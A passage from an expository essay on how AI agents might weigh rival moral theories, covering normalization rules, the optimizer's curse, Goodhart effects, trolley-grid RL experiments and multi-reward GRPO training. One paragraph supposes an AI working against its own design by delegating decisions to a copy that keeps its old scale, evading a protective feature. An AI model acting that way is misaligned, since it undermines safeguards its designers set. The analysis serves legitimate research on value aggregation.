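Whichever theory the argument favours, that theory prefers the bold option. Since there are only two options, all these rules select the one preferred by the theory with the greater credence, which is the bold one. If M is true, the argument has a 0.6 probability of favouring M, so always choosing boldly has an expected value on M of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. By symmetry, it is also worth 3.4 on N. Always playing safe is worth 4 on both. The agent's doubt about morality therefore doesn't excuse choosing boldly, because it knows in advance that the safe plan is better whichever theory is right. This criticism doesn't require comparing M's units with N's, because each comparison of 3.4 with 4 is within a single theory.

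Gustafsson gives another version in which the stakes don't depend on which theory the argument supports, since that dependence may seem contrived. A separate chance event makes the bold option worth either 7 on M and 1 on N, or the reverse, with equal probability. The safe option is worth 6 on both. The agent now chooses the bold option only when the likelier theory favours it. That plan is worth 5.3 on each theory, less than the 6 from always playing safe.

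A fixed exchange rate prevents the mistake, even if the rate is arbitrary. Suppose one unit on N is worth k units on M in the first version. After an argument for M, the bold option gains 0.6 and loses 0.4 × 3k, so the agent takes it only if k is below one half. After an argument for N, the bold option gains 0.6k and loses 0.4 × 3, so the agent takes it only if k is above 2. No value of k meets both conditions, so the agent never follows the plan that is worse on both theories.

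One reply is that the agent should choose a plan at the start and keep to it. Range normalization over whole plans would then select the safe one. Gustafsson objects that such an agent ignores the moral evidence it has since received, and that the starting point has no special authority over later choices. The agent could instead reconsider at each choice but keep measuring spread over all the plans that were available at the start. Its choice would then depend on options it can no longer reach, which he also finds implausible. Measuring over all possible options fails because the Borda scores become infinity minus infinity and some theories have no best or worst option.

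The fundamental prior avoids the losing plan because it keeps the exchange rate fixed. Gustafsson finds it hard to see how any exchange rate between theories could avoid being arbitrary, but he concludes that MEC with arbitrary fixed rates might still be the best approach, unless rationality forbids dividing one's credence between moral theories at all. His argument therefore supports keeping s constant more strongly than it counts against broad normalization. It doesn't help in choosing s, because s = 1 and s = 0.01 both avoid the losing plan.

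### When an AI's options expand

The range of options an AI can reach may grow enormously as it becomes more capable. In this example, the number of lives that the town's budget could create rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, while the values on L stay the same and Wreck is left out. The table shows range normalization with four reference sets, at credences of 0.95 in L and 0.05 in T.

| Reference set | s after the growth | Choice after the growth |
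|---|---|---|
| The options available now | 0.00001 | Serve |
| The options available at the start | 0.01 | Expand |
| A prior with a 1% chance of the larger menu | 0.00091 | Expand |
| A prior with a 20% chance of the larger menu | 0.00005 | Serve |

Measuring the spread again after each increase cancels the growth in T's stakes. This protects the town, but it discards T's implication that a million lives are worth a thousand times as much as a thousand lives. That ratio lies within T, so an agent can't dismiss it by saying that different theories share no unit.

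An agent that will measure again also has a reason to stop itself from doing so. It can foresee that it will choose Serve after the growth, even though on its original scale Serve would then be worth only 9.5 and Expand 500. It would give up a great deal to hand that later decision to a copy that kept the old scale. An AI built this way might therefore work against the part of its design that protects the town.

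A new option can also undo this protection. If the AI gains a way to harm the town (Wreck, worth −990) instead of a way to create more lives, T's best result stays at 1000 lives and both ranges are 1000. Then s is 1, and the AI chooses Expand. Measuring the ranges over the Pareto frontier would prevent this as long as Wreck had no advantage on T, but a more capable AI would be more likely to find a harmful option that had one.

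A fixed prior removes the incentive to resist measuring again, and what happens to the town then depends on the probabilities the prior gave to larger menus. With these values, the AI keeps choosing Serve after the menu grows only if the prior gave the larger menu a probability above about 10 per cent. If the number of lives later reached a billion and the prior had given that possibility no probability, the AI would choose Expand even with the prior in the last row.

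## Whether estimated stakes can be trusted

So far the town's agent has known how many lives its budget could create and how much a life on T is worth in points on L. A real agent would have to estimate both, and either estimate could be wrong by a large factor. The second disagreement is therefore over whether a hypothesis that seems to have the largest stakes really has them. Some writers think a careful agent should reduce large estimates before adding anything up, while others doubt that anyone could know by how much.

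### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

In 2006, the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worse than its estimate, even when the estimates are unbiased. Luke Muehlhauser explains the result in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Suppose each of several options has a true value, which unlimited time and money for analysis would reveal. A limited study estimates these values with errors that average zero for each option, and the agent picks the option with the highest estimate.

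If b is the truly best option and c is the chosen one, then V_c is at least as high as V_b, because the agent chose the highest estimate. On average V_b equals b's true value μ_b, which is at least as high as μ_c. So on average V_c is at least as high as μ_c, and it is strictly higher if another option has any chance of overtaking b. The agent is more likely to pick an option when it has overestimated that option's value.

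With three options of equal true value and normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. With thirty options, it is too high by about 2. The problem shrinks as the true values move apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in their *Correction to* the paper, recalculated the figures for three options after a reader questioned them:

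| Gap between true values, in standard deviations of the error | Average disappointment, as first published | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

### From options to hypotheses

Smith and Winkler's result concerns options. The extension below to value hypotheses uses the same mathematics but is not taken from them or the other writers discussed here. If an agent using MEC gives several hypotheses equal credence, the one with the largest estimated stakes has the most influence on the sum, so the agent acts much as if it had picked that hypothesis, even though MEC doesn't involve picking one.

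Each estimate of stakes is a product of several uncertain factors, so errors probably multiply instead of adding, and powers of ten are a natural way to measure them. Suppose an agent compares hypotheses whose true stakes are equal, and the base-10 logarithm of each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An error of one standard deviation then makes an estimate ten times too high or too low.

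| Number of hypotheses | Average error in the largest log estimate | Equivalent factor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 35 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 110 |
| 100 | 2.51 | about 300 |
| 1000 | 3.24 | about 1,700 |

Among 100 hypotheses with equal stakes, one would therefore seem to have about 300 times the stakes of a typical one. If the standard deviation were 2, the factor would be about 100,000.

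Tenfold errors are plausible. In the town example, Armstrong's random dictator gave an s of about 0.0005, while the donors' choices implied about 0.43, almost a thousand times higher. However, s can be overestimated only if it has a true value. If L and T share no real scale, s has no true value, and the curse applies only to factual quantities, such as the number of lives the budget could create.

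### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which describes how large the true values tend to be. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value. But the agent knows only the estimate, so it needs the average true value given that estimate. When the estimate is high, this average is usually lower than the estimate, because high estimates are often high partly by luck.

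Suppose the prior for the log stakes is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Given an estimate x, the log stakes are normal with

mean = x·τ²/(τ² + σ²) and variance = τ²σ²/(τ² + σ²).

Suppose τ and σ are both 1 and the estimated stakes are 1,000, so x is 3. The corrected log has mean 1.5 and variance 0.5. The median of the stakes is 10^1.5, or about 32, but their mean is about 119. The remaining uncertainty raises the mean because stakes ten times the median are further from it than stakes a tenth of the median. MEC uses the mean, so the agent should use 119.

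The same calculation applies to the town. With s still at 0.01, the agent chooses Serve below 9,500 lives and Expand above about 25,300. Suppose it expects projects like this to create about 1,000 lives, give or take a factor of ten, and a study then estimates that this one will create 1,000,000.

| Standard deviation of the study's error, in powers of ten | Median number of lives | Mean number of lives | Choice |
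|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Expand |
| 1 | 32,000 | 119,000 | Expand |
| 2 | 4,000 | 33,000 | Expand |
| 3 | 2,000 | 22,000 | Mix |

In the third row, an agent would choose Serve if it used the median. Under MEC it chooses Expand, even though it thinks the study's estimate is probably too high by a factor of hundreds.

Shrinking estimates doesn't change their order if they all have the same prior and are equally reliable, but it can if some are more reliable than others. A comment under Muehlhauser's essay describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with the number of coins plus a random error. One label reads 50 and has hardly any error. The other nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but their labels can be off by up to 19 either way. The highest of those labels reads 60, but the box labeled 50 is the best choice.

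If the agent has the right prior, it doesn't need to correct its estimates further for having compared many hypotheses. The *AISC team report*, written in 2023 at the AI Safety Camp research programme, explains why. Each corrected estimate is the average true value given everything the agent has observed. Since the agent's choice depends only on those observations, the corrected estimate of whatever it chooses is also right on average.

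### Karnofsky's argument and the replies

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, used this kind of correction to argue against giving by explicit calculation. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he objects to ranking charities by rough estimates without considering how reliable they are. Someone who reasoned this way would let a child drown to save a $1,000 suit if they wildly guessed that spending $1,000 on medical research would save two lives.

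He compares a restaurant that averages 5 stars over three reviews with one that averages 4.75 over 200. Most people would trust the second rating more. A beer-rating site adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Under that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky then applies the correction to Pascal's mugging. Suppose experience suggests that the value of one's actions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone claims that an action is worth X, but the claim is so rough that its error also has standard deviation X. The corrected value is

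X/(X² + 1),

which is 0.5 when X is 1, about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.001 when X is 1,000. Beyond a certain point, a more extravagant claim gives the agent less reason to act. By contrast, someone who allows a 99.99 per cent chance that the claim is worthless still values the action at 0.0001X, which grows without limit.

This result depends on the error growing as fast as the claim. If the error's standard deviation stayed at 10, the corrected value would be X/101, and a large enough claim would still outweigh its rivals. Assuming that the error grows with the claim is reasonable for a stranger's unsupported promise, but less so for a calculation about space settlement, where the number of planets may be huge and still fairly well known.

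Toby Ord agreed with adjusting estimates towards a prior, but said the criticism should be aimed at badly calculated expected values, not expected value itself. He also denied that a normal or log-normal prior suits cases like the mugging. He argued that even the cost-effectiveness of health programmes isn't log-normal, because some programmes do harm and others save about as much money as they cost, which makes their benefit per dollar arbitrarily high. Karnofsky answered that the log-normal was a better approximation in extreme cases than Ord allowed, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on it. The argument about rough estimates still holds under a different prior, but the claim that larger promises are worth less may not.

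Dario Amodei, who worked out the formula for GiveWell, thought the main objection was practical. In his view, maximizing expected value may be the right goal, but explicit calculations are often too unreliable a way to pursue it. Another commenter, Jonah S., answered that the true values of charitable projects may differ by many powers of ten and that intuition is often insensitive to such differences, so finding the best projects requires some calculation.

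David Barry's comment shows how much the width of the prior matters. He took a rough figure of $100 per life saved and assumed it was for a charity in the top 5 per cent of its field. The typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if cost-effectiveness varies by a factor of 10,000 across the middle 95 per cent of charities, but for about $260 if it varies by only a factor of ten.

### Where the prior comes from

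*The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that the Bayesian remedy requires a prior that donors rarely have. The remedy may work well for an organization with long records of both its estimates and the results. But nobody has measured the results of most charitable programmes, and many causes are new. When the analyst tries to estimate the chance that someone will develop whole-brain emulation in his lifetime, he goes from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 before compromising on 1 in 1,000. He prefers to look for projects that seem good on several different models and produce results that people can check.

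That is good advice for a donor, but an agent that maximizes expected value can't avoid having a prior. A very wide prior isn't a safe choice either. If the prior in the example above had a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the estimate of 1,000 would have a corrected median of about 250 but a corrected mean of about 2,100, so the agent would act on stakes about twice as large as the original estimate.

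The corrected mean also depends on what "unbiased" means. It could mean that the log of the error averages 0, or that the error multiplies the truth by 1 on average. Guy Srinivasan pointed out in a comment on Karnofsky's essay that a log-normal error can't do both. The calculations above assume the first meaning. Under the second, the corrected mean for an estimate of 1,000 is about 450, not 119.

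When there are many comparable hypotheses, an agent can learn the prior's width from the estimates themselves. Statisticians call this hierarchical modelling, and according to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a statistics blog post, Smith and Winkler's paper used it. In the example of 100 hypotheses with equal stakes, the log estimates would have a variance of about 1. If the agent knew that errors alone produce a variance of 1, it could infer that the true stakes hardly differ and give them all nearly the same value. If it instead assumed a prior with a standard deviation of 1, it would treat the hypothesis with the largest estimate as having about 18 times the stakes of a typical one. But the method requires independent knowledge of the errors and a large group of similar hypotheses, and the agent with the town has only L and T.

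### Why the tails decide

How much to correct an extreme estimate depends on how quickly probability falls in the tails of the distributions involved. Thomas and Kwa's *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) treats an estimate as the sum of a true value and an independent error. If both are normally distributed, each further step away from the average is much less likely than the last. A value at least four standard deviations above the mean, for example, has less than a 1 per cent chance of being at least five above it. A very high total is therefore most likely to combine a moderately high value with a moderately large error. Extreme values are much less rare in heavy-tailed distributions, so there a very high total most likely comes almost entirely from either the value or the error.

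*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that as an agent demands ever higher estimates, the expected true value falls back to its ordinary average if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. The agent then gains nothing by demanding higher estimates. The expected true value instead grows without limit if the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit.

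The theorems can be applied to stakes by treating the log of the true stakes as the true value. A normal prior and a normal error, each with standard deviation 1, halve the log of every estimate, so 10²⁰ shrinks to a median of 10¹⁰. If the prior has the same standard deviation but follows a power law, each further tenfold increase in stakes is about a quarter as likely as the last. The correction then divides every large estimate by about 26, so 10²⁰ shrinks only to a median of about 4 × 10¹⁸, and the mean is more than half the original estimate. Before any estimate, expected stakes on this prior are infinite, as in the St Petersburg game. Two agents could therefore agree about ordinary stakes and the size of errors, yet differ by a factor of hundreds of millions about an extreme claim, where neither has any data.

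Heavy-tailed error has the opposite effect. In one simulation in the AISC report, the size of the error varies at random from one option to the next, so a very high estimate is mostly a sign of a large error. As the estimate increases, the expected true value rises at first and then falls back to the prior's average. The best choice therefore has a fairly high estimate, but not the highest. An agent with errors like these should give a hypothesis with astronomical estimated stakes no more weight than an ordinary one.

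These results assume that errors are independent of true values, which Kwa and colleagues concede is unrealistic. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops this assumption and still finds that heavy-tailed error can make the expected true value fall as the estimate rises. Errors in estimated stakes seem likely to depend on the true stakes, because hypotheses about the distant future or the whole universe may have both larger stakes and larger errors.

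### Whether the corrected estimates are calibrated

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski questions the remedy and retracts an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning prevents this kind of predictable disappointment. The argument for the remedy shows only that the agent's estimates are right on average according to its own prior. If the prior is wrong, the estimates may be consistently too high, and updating on more observations may not fix this.

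The agent needs its estimates to be calibrated, meaning that nobody could improve them by a systematic rule, such as halving every estimate above a million. Bayesian methods usually guarantee calibration only if one of the agent's hypotheses is exactly true, but the world is more complicated than any hypothesis an agent inside it can represent. Methods that learn from past errors can become calibrated without that assumption, but only for the kinds of estimate the agent has often been able to check, so they offer little protection against rare, extreme ones.

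Demski also argues that a weighted mixture of imperfect utility functions is another imperfect utility function, so maximizing it should eventually go wrong as well. The AISC report agrees that a wrong prior brings the problem back. An agent could add a second prior about the errors in its first, but that one could be wrong too. If the second prior improved the estimates, the agent had not used all its knowledge in the first place.

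Armstrong replied that designers can define the correct utility function as the result of a specified process for working out human preferences. A large enough set of candidates then includes the correct one by definition. He and Demski agreed that including more information about human values would reduce the problem, though Armstrong wasn't sure this could eliminate it. His proposal answers the worry that the correct function might be missing from the candidates, but the agent could still misjudge the candidates' stakes. The agent can count the lives a project created and compare the number with its forecast, but it can't observe whether each life was worth 0.01 points on L or 1 point, so its errors about s could last indefinitely.

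### When the stakes are vast by definition

Shrinkage corrects errors in estimates, so it does nothing about stakes that no one has estimated. On T every life has equal value, and on "exponential" utilitarianism value doubles with each extra person. These claims are part of the hypotheses, so the agent can doubt only whether the hypotheses are true. A prior on which vast stakes are improbable therefore lowers the agent's credence in such hypotheses, much as a leverage penalty does. To justify that prior, the agent needs a reason to think that a moral theory is less likely to be true because its stakes are large.

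However, the agent may misjudge its credences, as Russell considers in the dialogue about Pascal's later muggings. Small probabilities are hard to estimate, and Pascal might be equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. These errors cancel out in the exponents but not in the probabilities. If the correct value is 10⁻¹⁵, for example, estimates of 10⁻¹⁴, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁶ average about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵. Such estimates are therefore too high on average, which suggests that Pascal should plan to discount them.

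In Russell's example, Pascal's prior for the probability that a mugger is honest is centred on 10⁻¹⁶, with a standard deviation of two powers of ten. He estimates the probability at 10⁻¹², with an error whose standard deviation is three powers of ten. Russell says he should divide this estimate by 225, but that figure seems to come from using the reciprocal of the variance instead of the variance. The corrected median is nearly 600 times lower than the estimate, but the corrected mean is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹², which is higher than the estimate. Pascal should therefore find the offer slightly more attractive after the correction. If the prior's standard deviation were one power of ten, he should divide his estimate by about 370. Russell's more general conclusion holds either way. The discount is finite for any given estimate, so Pascal should still accept some offers, and he should raise his estimate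 for a mugger who seems unusually dishonest.

Any correction to the agent's credence in T has the same limit in the town example. A lower credence raises the number of lives at which the agent switches to Expand, but a large enough number will always make it switch.

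## What happened when these rules were built into learning systems

Some researchers have built rules like these into agents that learn by trial and error. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) describe their work as the first concrete implementation of moral uncertainty in machine learning. Each moral theory gives the agent its own reward at every step, and the designer sets a credence for each theory. The agent must learn a single way of behaving that takes all the theories into account.

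The agent acts in small grids based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading for X people. If the agent is standing on a switch when the trolley reaches a fork, the trolley turns onto a side track and hits one bystander instead. Utilitarianism counts all harm, while deontology counts only harm the agent causes.

| | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 |

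As in the town example, a change of unit can change what MEC recommends. When X is 5, an agent using MEC switches if its credence in utilitarianism is above 20 per cent. If the designer multiplies deontology's values by 10, the agent switches only if that credence is above 71 per cent. Ecoffet and Lehman saw this kind of shift in their trained agents and looked for rules that would avoid it.

### Nash voting and variance voting

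In Nash voting, a separate neural network votes on behalf of each theory. All the networks start each episode (one complete run of the task) with the same budget. At each step, every network casts votes of any size for or against the available actions, and these are deducted from its budget. The agent multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total. Each network learns to vote to maximize choice-worthiness for its own theory, given how the others vote. Despite the name, this rule doesn't use the Nash product from bargaining.

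Credence multiplies the votes instead of the budgets so that a theory doesn't gain influence by being split into variants. Suppose credences of 0.4 in deontology and 0.6 in utilitarianism set the budgets, and each vote uses an amount of budget equal to its square. The networks could then cast votes of √0.4 and √0.6, or about 0.63 and 0.77, so utilitarianism would win. If the designer split deontology into two variants that give the same advice, with credence 0.2 each, their combined vote would be 2√0.2, or about 0.89, and deontology would win.

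Variance voting gives the networks no chance to vote tactically. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total choice-worthiness that theory i can expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then continues with its compromise policy. Let μᵢ(s) be the average of Qᵢ(s, a) over the k available actions. The expected variance for theory i is

σᵢ² = average over states s of (1/k)·Σₐ (Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))².

With credence pᵢ in theory i, the agent takes the action with the largest value of

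Σᵢ pᵢ·(Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s))/√(σᵢ² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Ecoffet and Lehman derive this rule from Nash voting. The derivation assumes that each theory's votes are a shifted and rescaled copy of its Q values, that each vote uses up budget equal to its square, and that the sequence of states is fixed. Shifting all of a theory's votes by the same amount doesn't change which action wins, so the network subtracts the mean, which uses the least budget. It then makes the votes as large as the budget allows. Since all theories have the same budget, this amounts to dividing each theory's values by σᵢ.

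Variance voting is a broad normalization because σᵢ² is an average over all the states the agent encounters. The training environment serves as the prior.

### Stakes, compromises and a doomsday button

Under Nash voting, the stakes didn't affect the outcome when the agent faced a single trolley problem. Each network used its whole budget on the action it ranked highest, so the theory with more credence determined the choice whatever the value of X. In another test, each episode contained two trolley problems, and the networks had no advance information about X in the second. They then learned to save some of their budget when little was at stake in the first. Under variance voting, the stakes affected the choice even in a single problem.

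To test for compromise, Ecoffet and Lehman put two people on the side track and added a large man whom the agent could push in front of the trolley.

| | Push | Switch | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Switching is nearly the best action on both theories when X is large. Under Nash voting, the agent always pushed the man or did nothing, apart from minor artefacts of training. The network whose theory had more credence could always secure the action that theory ranked highest, so it gained nothing by compromising. When the networks were trained without information about which theory they were voting against, the agent sometimes switched.

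Under variance voting, the agent readily chose the compromise. If we simplify the grid to a single choice, with X equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 10 as in training, the agent switches at X = 5 whenever its credence in utilitarianism is between about 31 and 80 per cent. At X = 10, the range widens to about 14 to 80 per cent.

But variance voting failed a test that Nash voting passed. Ecoffet and Lehman returned to the first trolley problem and added a "doomsday" action, worth −300 on utilitarianism and −10 on deontology. It is the worst action on both theories, and the agent never took it. Yet its presence made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously switched. The same simplified calculation gives the credence in utilitarianism that the agent needs before it switches:

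| X | Without doomsday | With doomsday |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 97% |
| 5 | 57% | 89% |
| 10 | 37% | 78% |

Doomsday increases utilitarianism's standard deviation from about 2.6 to 140 and deontology's from 0.5 to 4.5. Utilitarianism therefore loses influence relative to deontology by a factor of about six, just as L lost influence when the agent discovered that it could wreck the town. Deleting doomsday would fix this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that doomsday would have to be restored if a third theory favoured it, however small the credence in that theory.

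### When a decision takes several steps

Learning a sequence of actions caused further problems. In one grid, the agent had to lie to a guard before it could push the large man. Lying makes no difference under utilitarianism and is mildly wrong under deontology, so lying without then pushing the man is no better than doing nothing under the first theory and worse under the second. Many agents still lied and then didn't push him when they were trained with Q-learning, a standard method that assumes the best action will follow at every later step. The method calculated the utilitarian value of lying as if the agent would go on to push the man, but deontology won the vote at the next step. Ecoffet and Lehman fixed this by computing each theory's values from the actions the agent would actually take.

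That fix makes each theory's variance depend on the agent's own behaviour, so learning may never settle. In one of their examples, two theories have equal credence and favour opposite first actions. If the agent takes the action the second theory favours, the variances are 1,252 for the first theory and 1,300 for the second. The lower variance gives the first theory slightly more influence, so the agent switches to the action that theory favours. This reverses the variances, and the agent switches back. A scale fixed in advance would stop the cycle.

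Ecoffet and Lehman also explain why they didn't have the agent choose a theory at random. Suppose a theory with credence 0.1 per cent favours shutting down the internet forever. An agent that picks a theory at every step, with probabilities equal to its credences, has about a 63 per cent chance of shutting the internet down within a thousand steps.

In these experiments, the designers wrote the payoffs by hand and fixed the credences, although they could change the credences later without retraining the agent. Each result comes from a single training run. Nash voting was often unstable, and in those cases Ecoffet and Lehman reported the stage of training they judged closest to equilibrium. The three main findings are still convincing as demonstrations, because they follow from the payoffs and the voting rules. But the grids can't show how often such cases would arise in real decisions.

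In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025), Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues present a method for planning sequences of actions under moral theories that describe a situation in different ways, such as by numbers, duties or character. The method uses the philosopher Sven-Ove Hansson's "hypothetical retrospection", which judges a decision from the standpoint of the outcomes it might lead to. They test it on the decision whether to steal insulin for someone who needs it.

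*Accounting for Context* (2026) lets an agent's credences in utilitarianism and deontology depend on the situation. Credence and scale affect the weighted sum only through their product, so this can change a decision in the same way as letting the scale vary. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) combines several language models' judgements of moral dilemmas, giving more weight to reliable models. It does this separately for each moral theory, so the result is a consensus on what each theory implies, not on how to weigh the theories against each other.

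### Rewards that developers want together

Training language models with several rewards has produced much more evidence on scales. The important difference is that developers usually want all the rewards at once, whereas at most one of the rival hypotheses is right. A translation, for example, should be both accurate and readable, and failing badly at either makes it a bad translation. But if T is right, Expand is the best option, and its score of 0 on L doesn't matter.

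Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer receives a score. The training program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much more or less likely training makes each answer. If there are several rewards, developers can add them and normalize the total, or normalize each reward and then add.

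*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when developers add rewards before normalizing them, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the total's, provided the rewards are uncorrelated and the group is large. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1, so the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98. Normalizing each reward before adding makes both correlations about 0.71.

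They tested this in a simple game with 50 actions and three rewards, whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. Standard GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while all three improved when each reward was normalized first. But the same action had the highest average on every reward, so choosing the best action required no trade-off between them. The experiment shows that a noisy reward can interfere with learning more precise ones, which is different from a hypothesis dominating because more is at stake if it is true.

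The translation experiments show a conflict between two rewards. One language model learned to translate English into Chinese with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, but the readability reward could be high even for text that wasn't Chinese.

| Share of output not in Chinese | Before training | Add, then normalize | Add without dividing by the spread | Normalize each, then add |
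|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original readability reward | 14.7% | 68.7% | 70.7% | 5.6% |
| With a penalty for other languages | 14.7% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The same thing happened in Japanese. When the rewards were added before being normalized, the language model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, but its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60 and it sometimes answered in English. Another language model, acting as judge, chose its translations over the untrained version's 35.6 per cent of the time. When each reward was normalized separately, the judge chose the trained model's translations 68.8 per cent of the time.

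This is good evidence that the reward with the larger spread can dominate. However, the penalty in the second row removed most of the problem without any change to the scales, so a faulty reward was also a cause. Ichihara and colleagues also tried fixed scales estimated beforehand from older translation data. These worked almost as well, which suggests that the scale needs to be reasonable but doesn't need to be recalculated for every prompt. But the researchers warn that the right scale differs between kinds of text.

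Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, found a similar imbalance when they trained language models without correct answers to learn from. One reward measured how many of a model's answers agreed, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other measured its confidence, on a different scale. When they added the rewards together before normalizing them, confidence had roughly ten times as much influence on training as agreement, and accuracy fell. Normalizing each reward first helped, but training still broke down at around step 240 unless they used another safeguard.

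Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, recommend separate normalization for another reason. Suppose two answers can each earn 0 or 1 on two rewards. If one answer earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group, so earning both gives twice the advantage of earning one. It then normalizes the totals across the batch of prompts.

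Over five training runs on a task that required calling software tools, a small language model's average accuracy was 32.8 per cent with GDPO and 30.2 per cent with GRPO, and its formatting was correct 80.7 per cent of the time with GDPO and 76.3 per cent with GRPO. When Liu and colleagues stopped dividing the summed reward by its standard deviation, correct formatting fell to zero, which they attribute to unstable training. The rewards also had different ranges, from −3 to 3 for correctness and from 0 to 1 for formatting. This may have contributed, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the model still learned the format under ordinary GRPO with the same ranges.

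### What separate normalization loses

Developers sometimes give rewards different sizes on purpose. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained language models to write code with seven rewards, including one for passing every test, weighted at 0.60, and one for valid syntax, weighted at 0.05. Their method preserves these weights by adding the rewards in their original sizes, then divides the total by a number based on the correlations between rewards. The table gives the average percentage of problems solved on the first attempt across four sets of coding problems.

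| Parameters in the language model | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 25.96 | 25.95 | 28.05 |
| 1.5 billion | 35.59 | 35.40 | 36.39 |
| 3 billion | 43.29 | 43.41 | 45.56 |
| 7 billion | 47.28 | 48.88 | 51.49 |

Normalizing each reward separately made little difference except in the largest model. Researchers who propose a new method usually report that it performs best, so the smaller gaps between methods need independent tests. Still, these results are evidence against the idea that normalizing separately is always better than adding the rewards before normalizing.

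Normalizing over a set as narrow as one prompt's answers can also exaggerate small differences. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that GDPO in effect divides a reward's weight on each prompt by the reward's standard deviation among that prompt's answers. In a group of two answers, a difference of 0.01 in accuracy can therefore count as much as a difference of 0.5 on another prompt. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO with a single total reward, showing that dividing by the spread amplifies noise on prompts where the answers' scores hardly differ.

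In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), language-model agents received an extra reward at each step, scaled by a small coefficient that should have kept it minor. Normalization cancelled the coefficient and stretched the signal to full size. The agents' performance collapsed at all three coefficients tested, although the largest was ten times the smallest.

Rewards may not have equal influence even after each is normalized separately. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that, under idealized GDPO, a reward's total influence on a batch is proportional to the share of prompts on which its scores vary. If accuracy scores vary on 80 per cent of prompts and format scores on 10 per cent, accuracy has eight times the influence by this measure. Correcting for this reduced the training needed to reach high format compliance by up to 26 per cent.

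Developers can also ignore the size of the differences between scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes GOPO, a method that replaces the scores in each group with ranks, much as the Borda rule does for moral theories.

### Which results apply to rival hypotheses

In any weighted sum, a function's influence depends on the spread of its values as well as its weight. In the original town example with s = 1, the agent has a credence of 0.95 in L, but across the three options the weighted sum correlates at more than 0.99 with T's values and at about −0.96 with L's.

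The improvements in translation and coding don't show that L and T should have equal influence. A judge can check whether a translation is accurate and readable, but has no similar way to check whether an agent has balanced L and T correctly. Also, dividing out a spread loses nothing important when it comes from noise or a scorer's choice of units, but T's spread may reflect real stakes, and dividing it out would then discard that information.

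The problems with normalizing separately for each prompt carry over more directly, because they are problems of narrow normalization, which arise whether or not the hypotheses are rivals.

A reward can also have more or less influence on training than its weight suggests, which matters if credences are used as weights. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to answer mathematics problems correctly and briefly. Reducing the weight on brevity from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often its answers were too long, because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. An agent trained on L and T with weights of 0.95 and 0.05 might likewise learn mainly from T if T's reward were easier to obtain.

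Liu and colleagues had more success when they rewarded brevity only in correct answers. With GDPO, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, but the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. The equivalent for the town would be to count new lives only once the town's needs were met. That would protect the town no matter how many lives the budget could create, but it would replace T with a different hypothesis, on which new lives have no value while the town is in need.
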